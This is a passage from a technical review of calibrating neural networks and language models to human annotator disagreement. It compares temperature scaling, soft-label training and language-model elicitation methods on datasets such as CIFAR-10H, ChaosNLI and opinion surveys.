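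A temperature can change sets built with the threshold score only by altering the order of probabilities between images. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two images with outputs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (3/4, 1/4, 0). Any cut-off low enough to include the second label of the second image also includes all three labels of the first. A very high temperature turns the second output into (1/2, 1/2, 0), and a cut-off of 0.4 then includes the first two labels of the second image and none of the first image's. In the paper's test of a ResNet on ImageNet, with a required coverage of 99%, calibrating first noticeably reduced the size of the largest sets. Dabah and Tirer saw little change with this score, but they used a different coverage level and reported averages, so the two results do not contradict each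 other.

*Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) confirms that calibration enlarges adaptive sets and that low temperatures, which make the network more confident, shrink them. It proposes choosing the temperature to keep the sets small instead of to calibrate the probabilities. The table's last two columns show that the more confident outputs had larger gaps in coverage. Their sets were small partly because they covered the hard classes less often. Dabah and Tirer recommend fitting two temperatures, one for the probabilities people will read and another for the sets, with the second chosen according to how much uneven coverage the task can tolerate.

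The guarantee also applies only to labels like those used to set the threshold. Suppose a network always identifies the true class out of 100, but 20% of the held-out labels are random. To contain 90% of such labels, a set of k classes must satisfy 0.8 + 0.2 × k/100 ≥ 0.9, so it needs 50 classes, even though one is enough to contain the true class. Penso's thesis adjusts the threshold with an estimated noise model to avoid this.

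## Predicted probabilities as estimates of human disagreement

Most datasets keep only one label per input, so they can't show how people disagree about an image or sentence. Two datasets have dozens of labels per input, which lets researchers compare a network's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label.

### CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, asked 2,571 people online to classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each person saw 200 images and picked one of the ten classes for each. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 labels, with an average of 51 per image and a minimum of 47. Peterson and colleagues chose these images partly because they are only 32 pixels wide, and people seldom disagree about sharp photographs of clearly different things.

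ChaosNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short context. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels per example. The relevant part contains 3,113 sentence pairs from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. In one pair, the context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty annotators labeled the statement definitely correct and fifty chose neither.

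Careless answers would look just like disagreement, so Nie and colleagues made every annotator pass a test of five easy examples first. They then hid more easy examples among the real ones and blocked anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right.

The new majority label differed from the original in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. But Nie and colleagues had picked pairs on which only three of the five original annotators agreed. In a pilot with SNLI pairs on which all five had agreed, the average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. Results on ChaosNLI therefore concern unusually contested sentence pairs.

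### A perfect forecaster with a high calibration error

A network can be calibrated to majority labels and still be wrong about how much annotators disagree. If every image in a collection is like the dusk photograph, which 70% of annotators would label car, the majority label is always car. A network that always assigns car a probability of 1 then has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, while one that always assigns it 0.70 has an ECE of 0.30.

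In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) imagined an oracle that reports the share of annotators who chose each label for each sentence pair in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. The oracle always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is 75%. Its ECE is therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model that was right on 74% of the pairs.

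Baan and colleagues conclude that ECE against majority labels makes no sense when people really disagree. They propose comparing the output p with the annotators' shares q one input at a time. Their strictest measure is half the sum of the absolute differences:

DistCE = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

For the dusk photograph, the overconfident output has a DistCE of 0.256. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling made large errors rarer, but it also made almost exactly right outputs rarer. RoBERTa still ranked all three labels in the same order as the annotators on 62% of pairs, because temperature scaling can't change the order.

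DistCE needs many labels per input. Baan and colleagues call it a proper score, which is true only if q is the full label distribution. With one label per input, DistCE is one minus the probability of that label, and a network would get the best average DistCE by putting all its probability on the most common class.

Tao and colleagues answer the objection by keeping ECE but changing the labels. They draw one label per input at random from its annotators, compute the ECE, and average it over 100 such draws. This average measures how overconfident the network looks against one annotator's judgment at a time, and the oracle would score close to zero on it.

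*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) proposes a similar fix for two classes. SMECE compares the average prediction in each bin with the average soft label, so no random draws are needed. In simulations, a model that reported the exact probabilities had an SMECE of zero. When Leznik turned the probabilities into labels with a cut-off at one half, the same model's ordinary ECE stayed at 0.115, whether there were 500 examples or 10,000. Leznik also argues that ECE favours overconfident models when the labels are random draws from the true probabilities. This argument is wrong, because ECE averages the labels in each bin before comparing them with the predictions.

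These repairs fix the problem with majority labels but not the problem with pooling inputs. In the earlier mix of dusk photographs and unmistakable cars, a network that outputs (0.85, 0.125, 0.025) for every image has an ECE of zero against the annotators' labels but a DistCE of 0.15 on each image.

### Why majority labels give too low a temperature

In March 2026, Tao and colleagues showed that fitting a temperature T to majority labels leaves a network overconfident about what annotators would say. They consider ambiguous inputs on which a share q of annotators choose the majority class. With majority labels, the loss on each of these inputs is minus the logarithm of the majority class's predicted probability, so lowering T always reduces the loss if the network ranks that class first. With the annotators' shares as the target, the loss is lowest when the majority class gets a probability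 of about q, which requires a higher T if the network starts out above q. Clear inputs also affect the fitted temperature, but the ambiguous ones always pull it lower under majority labels than under the annotators' shares.

The proof assumes that the network gives the majority class a probability above q on every ambiguous input. The equation for the best temperature gives the same result with a weaker assumption. At the best T, the average logit of a label drawn from the softened outputs equals the average logit of the held-out labels. On an image the network gets right, the majority class has the highest logit, so replacing the majority label with a random annotator's label lowers the held-out average. The average for the softened outputs must fall to match, which requires a higher T. Images the network gets wrong may have the opposite effect, but an accurate network has few of those.

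If the held-out data were all dusk photographs, their majority labels would have an average logit of 7.917. That is the highest logit of any class, so T would fall towards zero instead of settling at the correct value of 3.

Tao and colleagues also argue that the remaining error grows with disagreement. This argument assumes that confidence is about the same on clear and ambiguous inputs. If a network is less confident on ambiguous inputs, the error grows more slowly and may not grow at all. On CIFAR-10H, the error did grow, from about 2% on images with almost no disagreement to about 18% on the most disputed ones.

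An experiment with artificial data shows the effect in isolation. Tao and colleagues drew points in a plane from three clusters. The outer two always belong to classes 0 and 2. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose class 1 and 30% class 2, so the majority label is always 1. They trained a small network on majority labels and corrected it with majority labels:

| Correction | ECE against majority labels | ECE against annotators' labels |
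|---|---|---|
| none | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| one temperature | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

The fitted temperature was 0.62, so it sharpened the outputs. If the clusters are equally large, a model that was completely certain about every point would have an error of 10% against the annotators, and all three corrections came close to that error. Anyone who checked them only against majority labels would have seen an improvement.

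### Results with real annotators

Tao and colleagues then corrected two image networks on half of CIFAR-10H and two language networks on half of ChaosNLI, and tested them on the other halves. All the figures give expected calibration error (ECE), measured against annotators' labels. Dirichlet calibration is the more flexible of the two corrections.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10H | RoBERTa, ChaosNLI | DeBERTa, ChaosNLI |
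|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 4.97% | 4.99% | 27.79% | 35.97% |
| one temperature | majority | 4.29% | 4.48% | 10.55% | 11.63% |
| Dirichlet | majority | 4.46% | 4.70% | 11.55% | 12.69% |
| one temperature | annotators' shares | 1.51% | 0.85% | 3.22% | 3.45% |
| one temperature | one random annotator per input | 1.45% | 0.81% | 2.82% | 3.20% |
| Dirichlet | annotators' shares | 1.25% | 0.72% | 2.57% | 3.19% |

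The ResNet's temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the annotators' shares. If only two classes are plausible, a prediction of 98% at the lower temperature becomes 92% at the higher one. The network agrees with the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels on 97.3% of the images, so the lower temperature should bring its average confidence to about 97%. An error of 4.29 points then means that a random annotator agrees with the network only about 93% of the time.

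One label per input is enough to fit the temperature, provided that it comes from a randomly chosen annotator. Over five random draws of single labels on CIFAR-10H, the fitted temperature averaged 3.17, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A single label is weak evidence of how annotators disagree about an image, but the fit estimates only one number from 5,000 images, so the randomness averages out. Across all eight combinations of dataset and network in the paper, the ECE with single labels was within 0.6 percentage points of the ECE with the full label shares. A team with a fixed budget therefore needs only one label per calibration input, but it should not replace disputed labels with a consensus.

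With majority labels, the flexible Dirichlet correction had a higher ECE than a single temperature in all four columns. Tao and colleagues take this as proof that the choice of labels, not the choice of method, limits calibration. The claim about labels is well supported, since the same Dirichlet correction had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE in the table when fitted to the share of annotators who chose each class. It is less certain that flexibility does harm. On the ResNet, the difference was 0.17 points, while the result for a single temperature had a standard deviation of 0.25 points across random splits of the data. On ChaosNLI, even with majority labels, the Dirichlet correction had a slightly better Brier score than a single temperature (0.535 against 0.537 for RoBERTa).

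Tao and colleagues also offer a method for engineers who have only majority labels. It measures how far the network's probability for the majority label falls short of one, on average, and spreads that amount evenly over all the classes in each label. Fitting a temperature to these smoothed labels gave an ECE of 1.57% on the ResNet and 4.16% on RoBERTa. But because the amount comes from the network, the method works only if that amount is close to the annotators' average disagreement. It failed on one network for skin images, where it gave a temperature of 3.98 and the annotators' shares gave 2.68.

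All the medical annotations in the paper are synthetic, including those for the skin images. For ISIC 2019, a set of photographs of eight skin conditions, Tao and colleagues simulated nine dermatologists per image from a table of how often doctors confuse one condition with another. For DermaMNIST, a set of smaller skin images, they simulated five. Every melanoma had the same chance of being called a harmless mole, regardless of how it looked. A single temperature fitted to majority labels left errors of 17% to 25% on these datasets, but their size depends on the simulated doctors and may differ with real ones.

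### Training on the annotators' shares

A network can also train on the annotators' shares, using them as soft labels instead of one-hot labels. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network this way on CIFAR-10H and tested them on the 50,000 images normally used for training. Compared with training on one-hot labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% and log loss fell from 0.7 to 0.5. On ImageNet photographs that were less similar to the training images, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

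A more recent case for soft labels first appeared in November 2025. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, their shares are the correct target and a majority label is a distortion of it. They took large pretrained networks, kept them fixed, and trained a small classifier on top with either soft or majority labels. These are averages over ten runs, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the annotators' shares to the output:

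| Dataset | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, 1,103 selected images | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN, politeness of messages | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

The reduction in divergence is 32% on CIFAR-10H and 13% and 16% on the other two datasets, an average of about 20%. Singh and colleagues give the average as 32%, which is the figure for CIFAR-10H alone. Even at 20%, the improvement is far larger than the variation between runs.

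A bigger gap in their main comparison is that they did not correct the networks trained on majority labels, which tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling might have removed much of the difference with almost no extra work.

Another difficulty is that collecting new labels also fixes old mistakes. If new annotators correct a wrong label in the original dataset, any resulting improvement comes from the correction, not from using soft labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (May 2026). They asked 480 people to relabel handwritten digits from MNIST and artificial digits from Ambiguous-MNIST. About six people annotated each image, answering yes, no or unsure for every digit from 0 to 9.

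The artificial digits are blends of two digits. Their original labels are soft labels taken from another network's probabilities without any human input, much like a teacher's outputs in distillation. The human majority differed from the original label on about 33% of the artificial digits, compared with 3% of the MNIST digits.

Pavlovic and colleagues trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels, and on the new soft labels. These results are for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on images that people disagreed about:

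| Training labels | MNIST, accuracy | MNIST, KL | Ambiguous-MNIST, accuracy | Ambiguous-MNIST, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 73.9% | 2.214 | 56.3% | 1.612 |
| new majority | 73.7% | 1.661 | 60.7% | 0.905 |
| new soft labels | 76.6% | 0.669 | 65.1% | 0.479 |

Relabelling and softening the labels each added 4.4 points of accuracy on the artificial digits, but relabelling added nothing on MNIST. Soft labels sharply reduced the divergence on both datasets, though they hardly changed LeNet's divergence on images that everyone agreed about.

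The synthetic soft labels did worst on the artificial digits. A network trained on them agreed with them on 88% of the disputed images, but with the human majority on only 56%. So soft labels don't help if they spread probability across the classes differently from people. This result covers only one way of generating labels, tested with small networks on digits, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against extending it to natural photographs or text.

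### Correcting afterwards or retraining

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, November 2026) provides the comparison missing from the case for soft-label training. Five annotators had rated each of 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram as mild, moderate or severe, and the network had to predict how their ratings were split. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments.

Bisharat and colleagues trained two otherwise identical networks, one on majority labels and the other on the share of annotators who chose each label. They then applied corrections of increasing complexity and measured the Brier score against the annotators' shares. Because five annotators are a small sample, even a network that correctly predicted how the whole population divides would not match their shares exactly. The best achievable score, estimated by simulation, was 0.069.

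| Training labels | Correction | Brier score | Share of the achievable improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| majority | none | 0.294 | 0% |
| majority | one temperature, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| majority | more flexible, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| majority | 12 parameters, fitted to annotators' shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| annotators' shares | none | 0.155 | 62% |
| annotators' shares | 12 parameters, fitted to annotators' shares | 0.137 | 70% |

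Without correction, training on the annotators' shares nearly halves the score, from 0.294 to 0.155 (lower is better). Correcting the ordinary network instead gives a slightly better score of 0.144. Doing both improves the score by another 0.007, a small gain that was consistent across all five random seeds.

The large gains that Singh and Pavlovic and their colleagues found are therefore real, but they may reflect the overconfidence of the networks used for comparison more than a need to retrain. A rough comparison on ChaosNLI also suggests this. Tao and colleagues' RoBERTa, with one temperature fitted to annotators' shares, had a log loss of 0.862 nats. Singh and colleagues put the annotators' average entropy at 59% of the maximum for three classes, or about 0.65 nats. Subtracting that leaves a divergence of about 0.21, compared with 0.319 for the classifier trained on soft labels. The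 networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

The study's results are consistent with Tao and colleagues' findings that the choice of labels matters and that one label per comment is enough to fit the correction (the Brier score was 0.146 either way). The results differ for flexible corrections fitted to majority labels. In this study, the more flexible correction lowered the Brier score to 0.164, compared with 0.182 for a single temperature. The difference is probably due in part to the measures, because the Brier score covers every class and the ECE, which Tao and colleagues emphasise, covers only the top one.

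Bisharat and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other datasets. On EPIC, where annotators judge whether a text is ironic, a single temperature and the 12-parameter type of correction each achieved 63% of the possible improvement, and retraining achieved 67%. On ConvAbuse, which grades abuse towards chatbots on five levels, the three methods achieved 27%, 22% and 32% respectively. They describe temperature scaling as recovering most of the closable gap on all three datasets. On ConvAbuse, it recovered most of what the best method did, but even retraining left about two thirds of the gap.

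EPIC also records each annotator's gender. On 26% of the texts, the majority of men and the majority of women gave different answers. A network trained on the pooled shares matched both groups better than a corrected network trained on majority labels, but the gap between the groups was the same, with Brier scores of 0.244 for women and 0.205 for men (lower is better). A label distribution always describes a particular group of annotators, and one output per text can't match two groups whose answers are distributed differently.

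### Does the network know which inputs people dispute?

A network's probabilities can match the annotators well on average and still be a poor guide to any single input. In the cyberbullying study, the correlation between a network's confidence and the entropy of the annotators' labels had a magnitude of only about 0.12, whether the network was trained on majority labels or on label shares. For a random pair of one disputed and one undisputed comment, the network's uncertainty ranked the two correctly 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and correcting the probabilities didn't help.

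The networks seem to have learned that people usually disagree about these comments, so they predict intermediate probabilities for nearly all of them. These predictions are good for a typical comment but bad for the few that everybody rates the same. The Brier score was 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split the annotators three to two, and 0.32 to 0.34 on unanimous ones.

Singh and colleagues report the opposite, that networks trained on soft labels are uncertain about the same examples as people. With soft labels, the correlation between the entropy of the network's predictions and the entropy of the annotators' labels rose from 0.353 to 0.493 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.130 to 0.284 on ChaosNLI. Pavlovic and colleagues found stronger correlations. On the artificial digits, the correlation between one network's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure was −0.72 with soft labels,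 −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with synthetic ones.

Some of this conflict comes from how the studies chose and measured their inputs. Singh and colleagues selected their CIFAR-10H images to cover the whole range from agreement to disagreement as evenly as possible, and a wider range makes a correlation higher. Nearly all the Instagram comments are disputed, and five labels per comment give only a noisy estimate of the disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues took their correlations from the last five epochs of training, apparently on the training images themselves, where a network can reproduce the soft labels it was given.

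The subject matter probably accounts for the rest. The image shows whether a blurred digit could be a 4 or a 9, but how severe an insult seems depends on the reader, and the text may contain few clues about who will read it. Even on ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels per pair, the correlation is 0.284, so a straight-line fit to the network's entropy would explain only about 8% of the variation in the annotators' entropy.

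## Language models as estimators of label uncertainty

The networks in those comparisons needed labelled examples of their task. Many annotation projects now skip that step and send each text to a language model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Suppose 70% of annotators would say that an online comment expresses annoyance, 25% amusement and 5% sadness. There are three ways to get an estimate of these shares from a language model:

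1. List the emotions as options A, B and C, end the prompt with "Answer:", and read off the model's probabilities for the three letters, rescaled to sum to one.
2. Ask for the label many times, drawing each answer at random from the model's probabilities, and count how often each label comes up.
3. Ask the model to write down the percentage of annotators who would choose each label.

A language model's token probabilities can be overconfident, just like an image classifier's. If the model answers straight away, repeated samples at a temperature of 1 reproduce those probabilities with added noise, so they are equally overconfident. Many studies sample at a lower temperature, which sharpens the probabilities further. Even if the correct probabilities were 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and the model matched them exactly, sampling at 0.7 would turn them into 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. Small samples also miss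 rare labels. At a temperature of 1, ten samples would contain no "sadness", the label with probability 0.05, 60% of the time.

The percentages a language model states are generated text and need not match the probability that it would answer "annoyance", so they can be much more or much less spread out than its answers.

### Why next-token prediction favours calibration

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, trains a language model with cross-entropy loss on a huge body of text in which similar passages continue in different ways. The model usually sees most of this text no more than a few times, so it has less chance to memorise its training data than an image classifier does. Each next token is close to a fresh draw from the true distribution, so cross-entropy rewards correct probabilities.

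*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a short argument for this. Take the set of outputs whose probability is above some threshold, multiply all their probabilities by a factor s, and renormalise. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is

(the model's total probability for the set) − (the set's real frequency)

If the two differ, some rescaling would lower the loss, and a flexible model should have learned it during training. The derivation works for any set of outputs.

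Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to whole answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share with how often that group was right. Their theory predicts calibration when a pretrained model could easily learn to predict its own spread of answers before it starts writing. In more than 650 experiments, pretrained models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. When they first reasoned through maths problems step by step, they became underconfident. On easy problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

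These questions each have one right answer, so good calibration here doesn't establish that the same probabilities match annotators' shares.

### What later training does to the probabilities

After pretraining, developers train the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward

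Σ_k p_k r_k

where r_k is the expected reward for answer k. This sum is largest when all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. If the reward is 1 for matching a randomly chosen annotator, always answering "annoyance" earns 0.70 on average, while answering in the annotators' own proportions earns only 0.555.

Training on human preferences usually includes a penalty, β KL(p‖p⁰), for moving away from the pretrained probabilities p⁰. The best probabilities are then proportional to

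p⁰_k exp(r_k / β)

Suppose the pretrained model assigns exactly the right probabilities to the comment's labels, and only "annoyance" earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.45, the probabilities become 0.956 for annoyance, 0.037 for amusement and 0.007 for sadness. This resembles the overconfidence of an image classifier, but amusement is still five times as probable as sadness, because both earned the same reward. A temperature of about 2.55 would bring annoyance back to 0.70 but leave the others at 0.20 and 0.10, reducing the correct ratio of five to two. Real training may not reach this optimum, but the example shows that a temperature may be the wrong correction even when training changed only the total spread.

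OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed early on that the pretrained GPT-4's probabilities for answer options closely matched how often those options were right. The test used a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Later training reduced this calibration significantly. On multiple-choice questions from a separate set of exams, the model did about equally well before and after that training, so the loss of calibration didn't come with much better answers on those questions.

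Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the MMLU comparison on newer models with public weights. They also separated the effect of the training from that of the chat format, in which the model replies to a user. These are expected calibration errors (ECE) for the token probabilities:

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
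|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 4.3% | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 6.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Most of the damage comes from training. Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 8.7 points between the first and last columns. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the error as covering all four options, but a Gemma 4B that was completely certain of every answer would have an error of only about 21% by that measure. The figures therefore appear to cover only the top answer.

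Stated confidence was no better in their tests. They presented each of the four options as the model's own answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Gemma 4B's error was 71%. Only one option in four is right, so if the error was all overconfidence, the average stated confidence was about 96%, and the four confidences for a question summed to nearly 400%. When the same answer appeared in the user's message instead, the six models' stated percentages were 18 points lower on average. To get a label distribution, it is therefore better to ask for all the percentages together.

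It is less clear which part of the later training is responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy on example answers, left the model fairly well calibrated, and further training on preferences made its calibration much worse. But supervised fine-tuning can cause overconfidence too. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) added label smoothing at that stage and reduced calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Incentives also matter, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing (*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

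### Does reasoning help predict disagreement?

Reasoning before answering might help a model consider how different people would read a text. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using data on hate speech, preferences between chatbot replies, and emotions in Reddit comments. They split the emotion task into three yes-or-no questions, about positive, negative and ambiguous emotion, which made five datasets in total.

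They compared ordinary chat models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, with models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 learned to do so through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, mostly in maths and code. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters. If p is the share of annotators who say yes and p̂ is the model's estimate, the two measures were

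variance correlation = the correlation, over inputs, of p(1 − p) with p̂(1 − p̂)

distance = the average of |p − p̂|

For two classes, p(1 − p) is half the off-diagonal mass of the input, so the first measure shows whether the model's spread rises and falls with the annotators'. It can miss large errors that the distance detects. For example, annotator shares of 0.4 and 0.5 with estimates of 0.1 and 0.2 give a perfect correlation, and an estimate of 0.8 for a share of 0.2 gives the correct variance.

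Stated percentages had a smaller distance than sampled answers in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen texts and 98.3% on disputed ones. However, the comparison favours stated percentages, because Ni and colleagues requested the most likely human label when sampling answers. A model that correctly predicted that 70% of annotators would say yes should then answer yes every time. They also took only ten samples, at temperatures of 0.6 or 0.7. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label, which was the task given in the prompt.

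The effect of reasoning was clearest on texts where between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority. These are average distances for stated percentages, with no examples in the prompt:

| Dataset | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, step by step | DeepSeek-R1 family |
|---|---|---|---|
| chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
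| negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models on every dataset. The R1 models did worse than chat models reasoning step by step, but better than chat models answering directly on four of the five datasets, so the table doesn't show that R1-style reasoning is simply harmful. With five examples in the prompt, the R1 models did worst on four of the five datasets. Forcing them to reason for longer made little difference. Results on randomly chosen texts were mixed: the R1 models had the smaller distance in 62% of comparisons and the higher variance correlation in 40%.

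Ni and colleagues read 40 texts on which the two kinds of model differed. In 85% of cases, the R1 model treated the annotation guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people's different backgrounds. They suggest that training on problems with a single verifiable answer encourages this. That is plausible, but the four smaller R1 models learned by imitating the largest one's output, so only the largest is a direct test of such training.

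All the averages in the table are poor in absolute terms. Because the minority share on these texts is at least one third, a program that always answered 50% would have a distance of at most 0.167. Small language models fine-tuned on thousands of annotated texts did better than 0.167 on four of the five datasets, with distances from 0.094 to 0.153 for the better of the two models.

### Emotion labels

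With 28 labels instead of two, a model can also spread its probability over the wrong ones. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled with emotions by three to five people. The researchers collected 40 responses per comment from each of four models and compared the frequency of each emotion with its share among the annotators. Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no label in common.

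The models did well on emotions that usually come with a characteristic word. The correlation between a model's frequencies and the annotators' shares was between 0.63 and 0.76 for gratitude. It was at most 0.18 for realization and 0.15 for approval, because recognising these takes some understanding of what the writer meant. Three of the four models also assigned disapproval much more often than people did.

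They were weak at recognising which comments people disagree about. The correlation between the entropy of a model's responses and that of the annotators' labels was between 0.20 and 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller network fine-tuned on this kind of data, reached 0.47. Inoshita and colleagues then tried three corrections, fitted to the annotators' shares on other comments:

| Correction | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3, 8B |
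|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.584 | 0.453 |
| one temperature | 0.546 | 0.562 | 0.572 | 0.449 |
| subtracting each label's average excess | 0.505 | 0.559 | 0.518 | 0.487 |
| isotonic regression for each label | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.500 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models and increased it for Qwen. The fine-tuned RoBERTa had a divergence of 0.299 without any correction. Scaling the logits by a single temperature hardly helped, which suggests that general overconfidence is a small part of the problem. But if the logits are logarithms of the sampled frequencies, the probability of an emotion that never appears in 40 responses stays at zero at any temperature, whereas isotonic regression can raise it.

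Part of the remaining gap comes from how the models were tested. Even a perfect model would score above zero when compared with only three to five annotators, and comments on which no two annotators shared a label made up a quarter of the sample but only 6.3% of the whole collection. RoBERTa's lead may also be inflated, because the comments came from the same collection as its training data.

### Matching the answers to surveys

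Opinion surveys avoid the shortage of annotators, since hundreds or thousands of people answer each question. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three models with the World Values Survey. The average entropy of people's answers was 0.766, apparently on a scale where 1 is an even split. The entropy was 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' token probabilities and 0.83 to 0.87 for their stated percentages, so the stated percentages were closer to people's answers but slightly too flat. A flat estimate can score well just because people's answers are also flat. Of the 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-best match for one model's percentages because Mongolians' answers were nearly evenly split.

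The two methods picked the same top answer on only 56% to 68% of questions, so Liu and colleagues mix the two distributions so that the top answer is usually the one the model would give. Across six models and three other sets of survey data, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the average distance from people's answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is useful for describing the model's behaviour, but the stated percentages were better for estimating what people think.

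The best method also depends on the stage of training. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used 59 survey questions about the economy. They either had a model answer many times in its own words, as if in an interview, or asked it for the percentages. The figures are half the sum of the absolute differences from the real shares:

| Model | Pretrained, sampled | After later training, sampled | Pretrained, stated | After later training, stated |
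|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Later training made sampled answers much worse, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.5 for those models. It improved the stated percentages for two of the three. Claude Opus 4.6's stated percentages scored best, at 0.142. An even split over the options would score 0.271, and the pretrained models' samples were hardly better than that, though they clearly beat an even split on a measure that treats neighbouring answers as near misses. No company has released the pretrained version of a frontier model, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

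*SimBench* (2025) helps explain such mixed results. It found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them where opinion is divided, because tuning makes models better at following the task but also lowers the entropy of their answers. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that the method used to elicit a model's answers strongly affects how well they match individual respondents' answers.

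Later training doesn't have to reduce the spread. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, collected more than 90 tasks in which many answers are valid, such as opinions and random draws. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many answers to it in random order. The model trains with cross-entropy on the answers only, going through the data once. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions that it had not trained on, the Jensen–Shannon divergences of the token probabilities were:

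| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Over seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 cases, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. The tuned models also put over 90% of their probability on valid answers, compared with about 50% for the pretrained models. The pretrained models' figures above are therefore rescaled from a much smaller total. But the tuned models do worse than instruction-tuned ones on ordinary tasks with one right answer.

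### Which labels do the models confuse?

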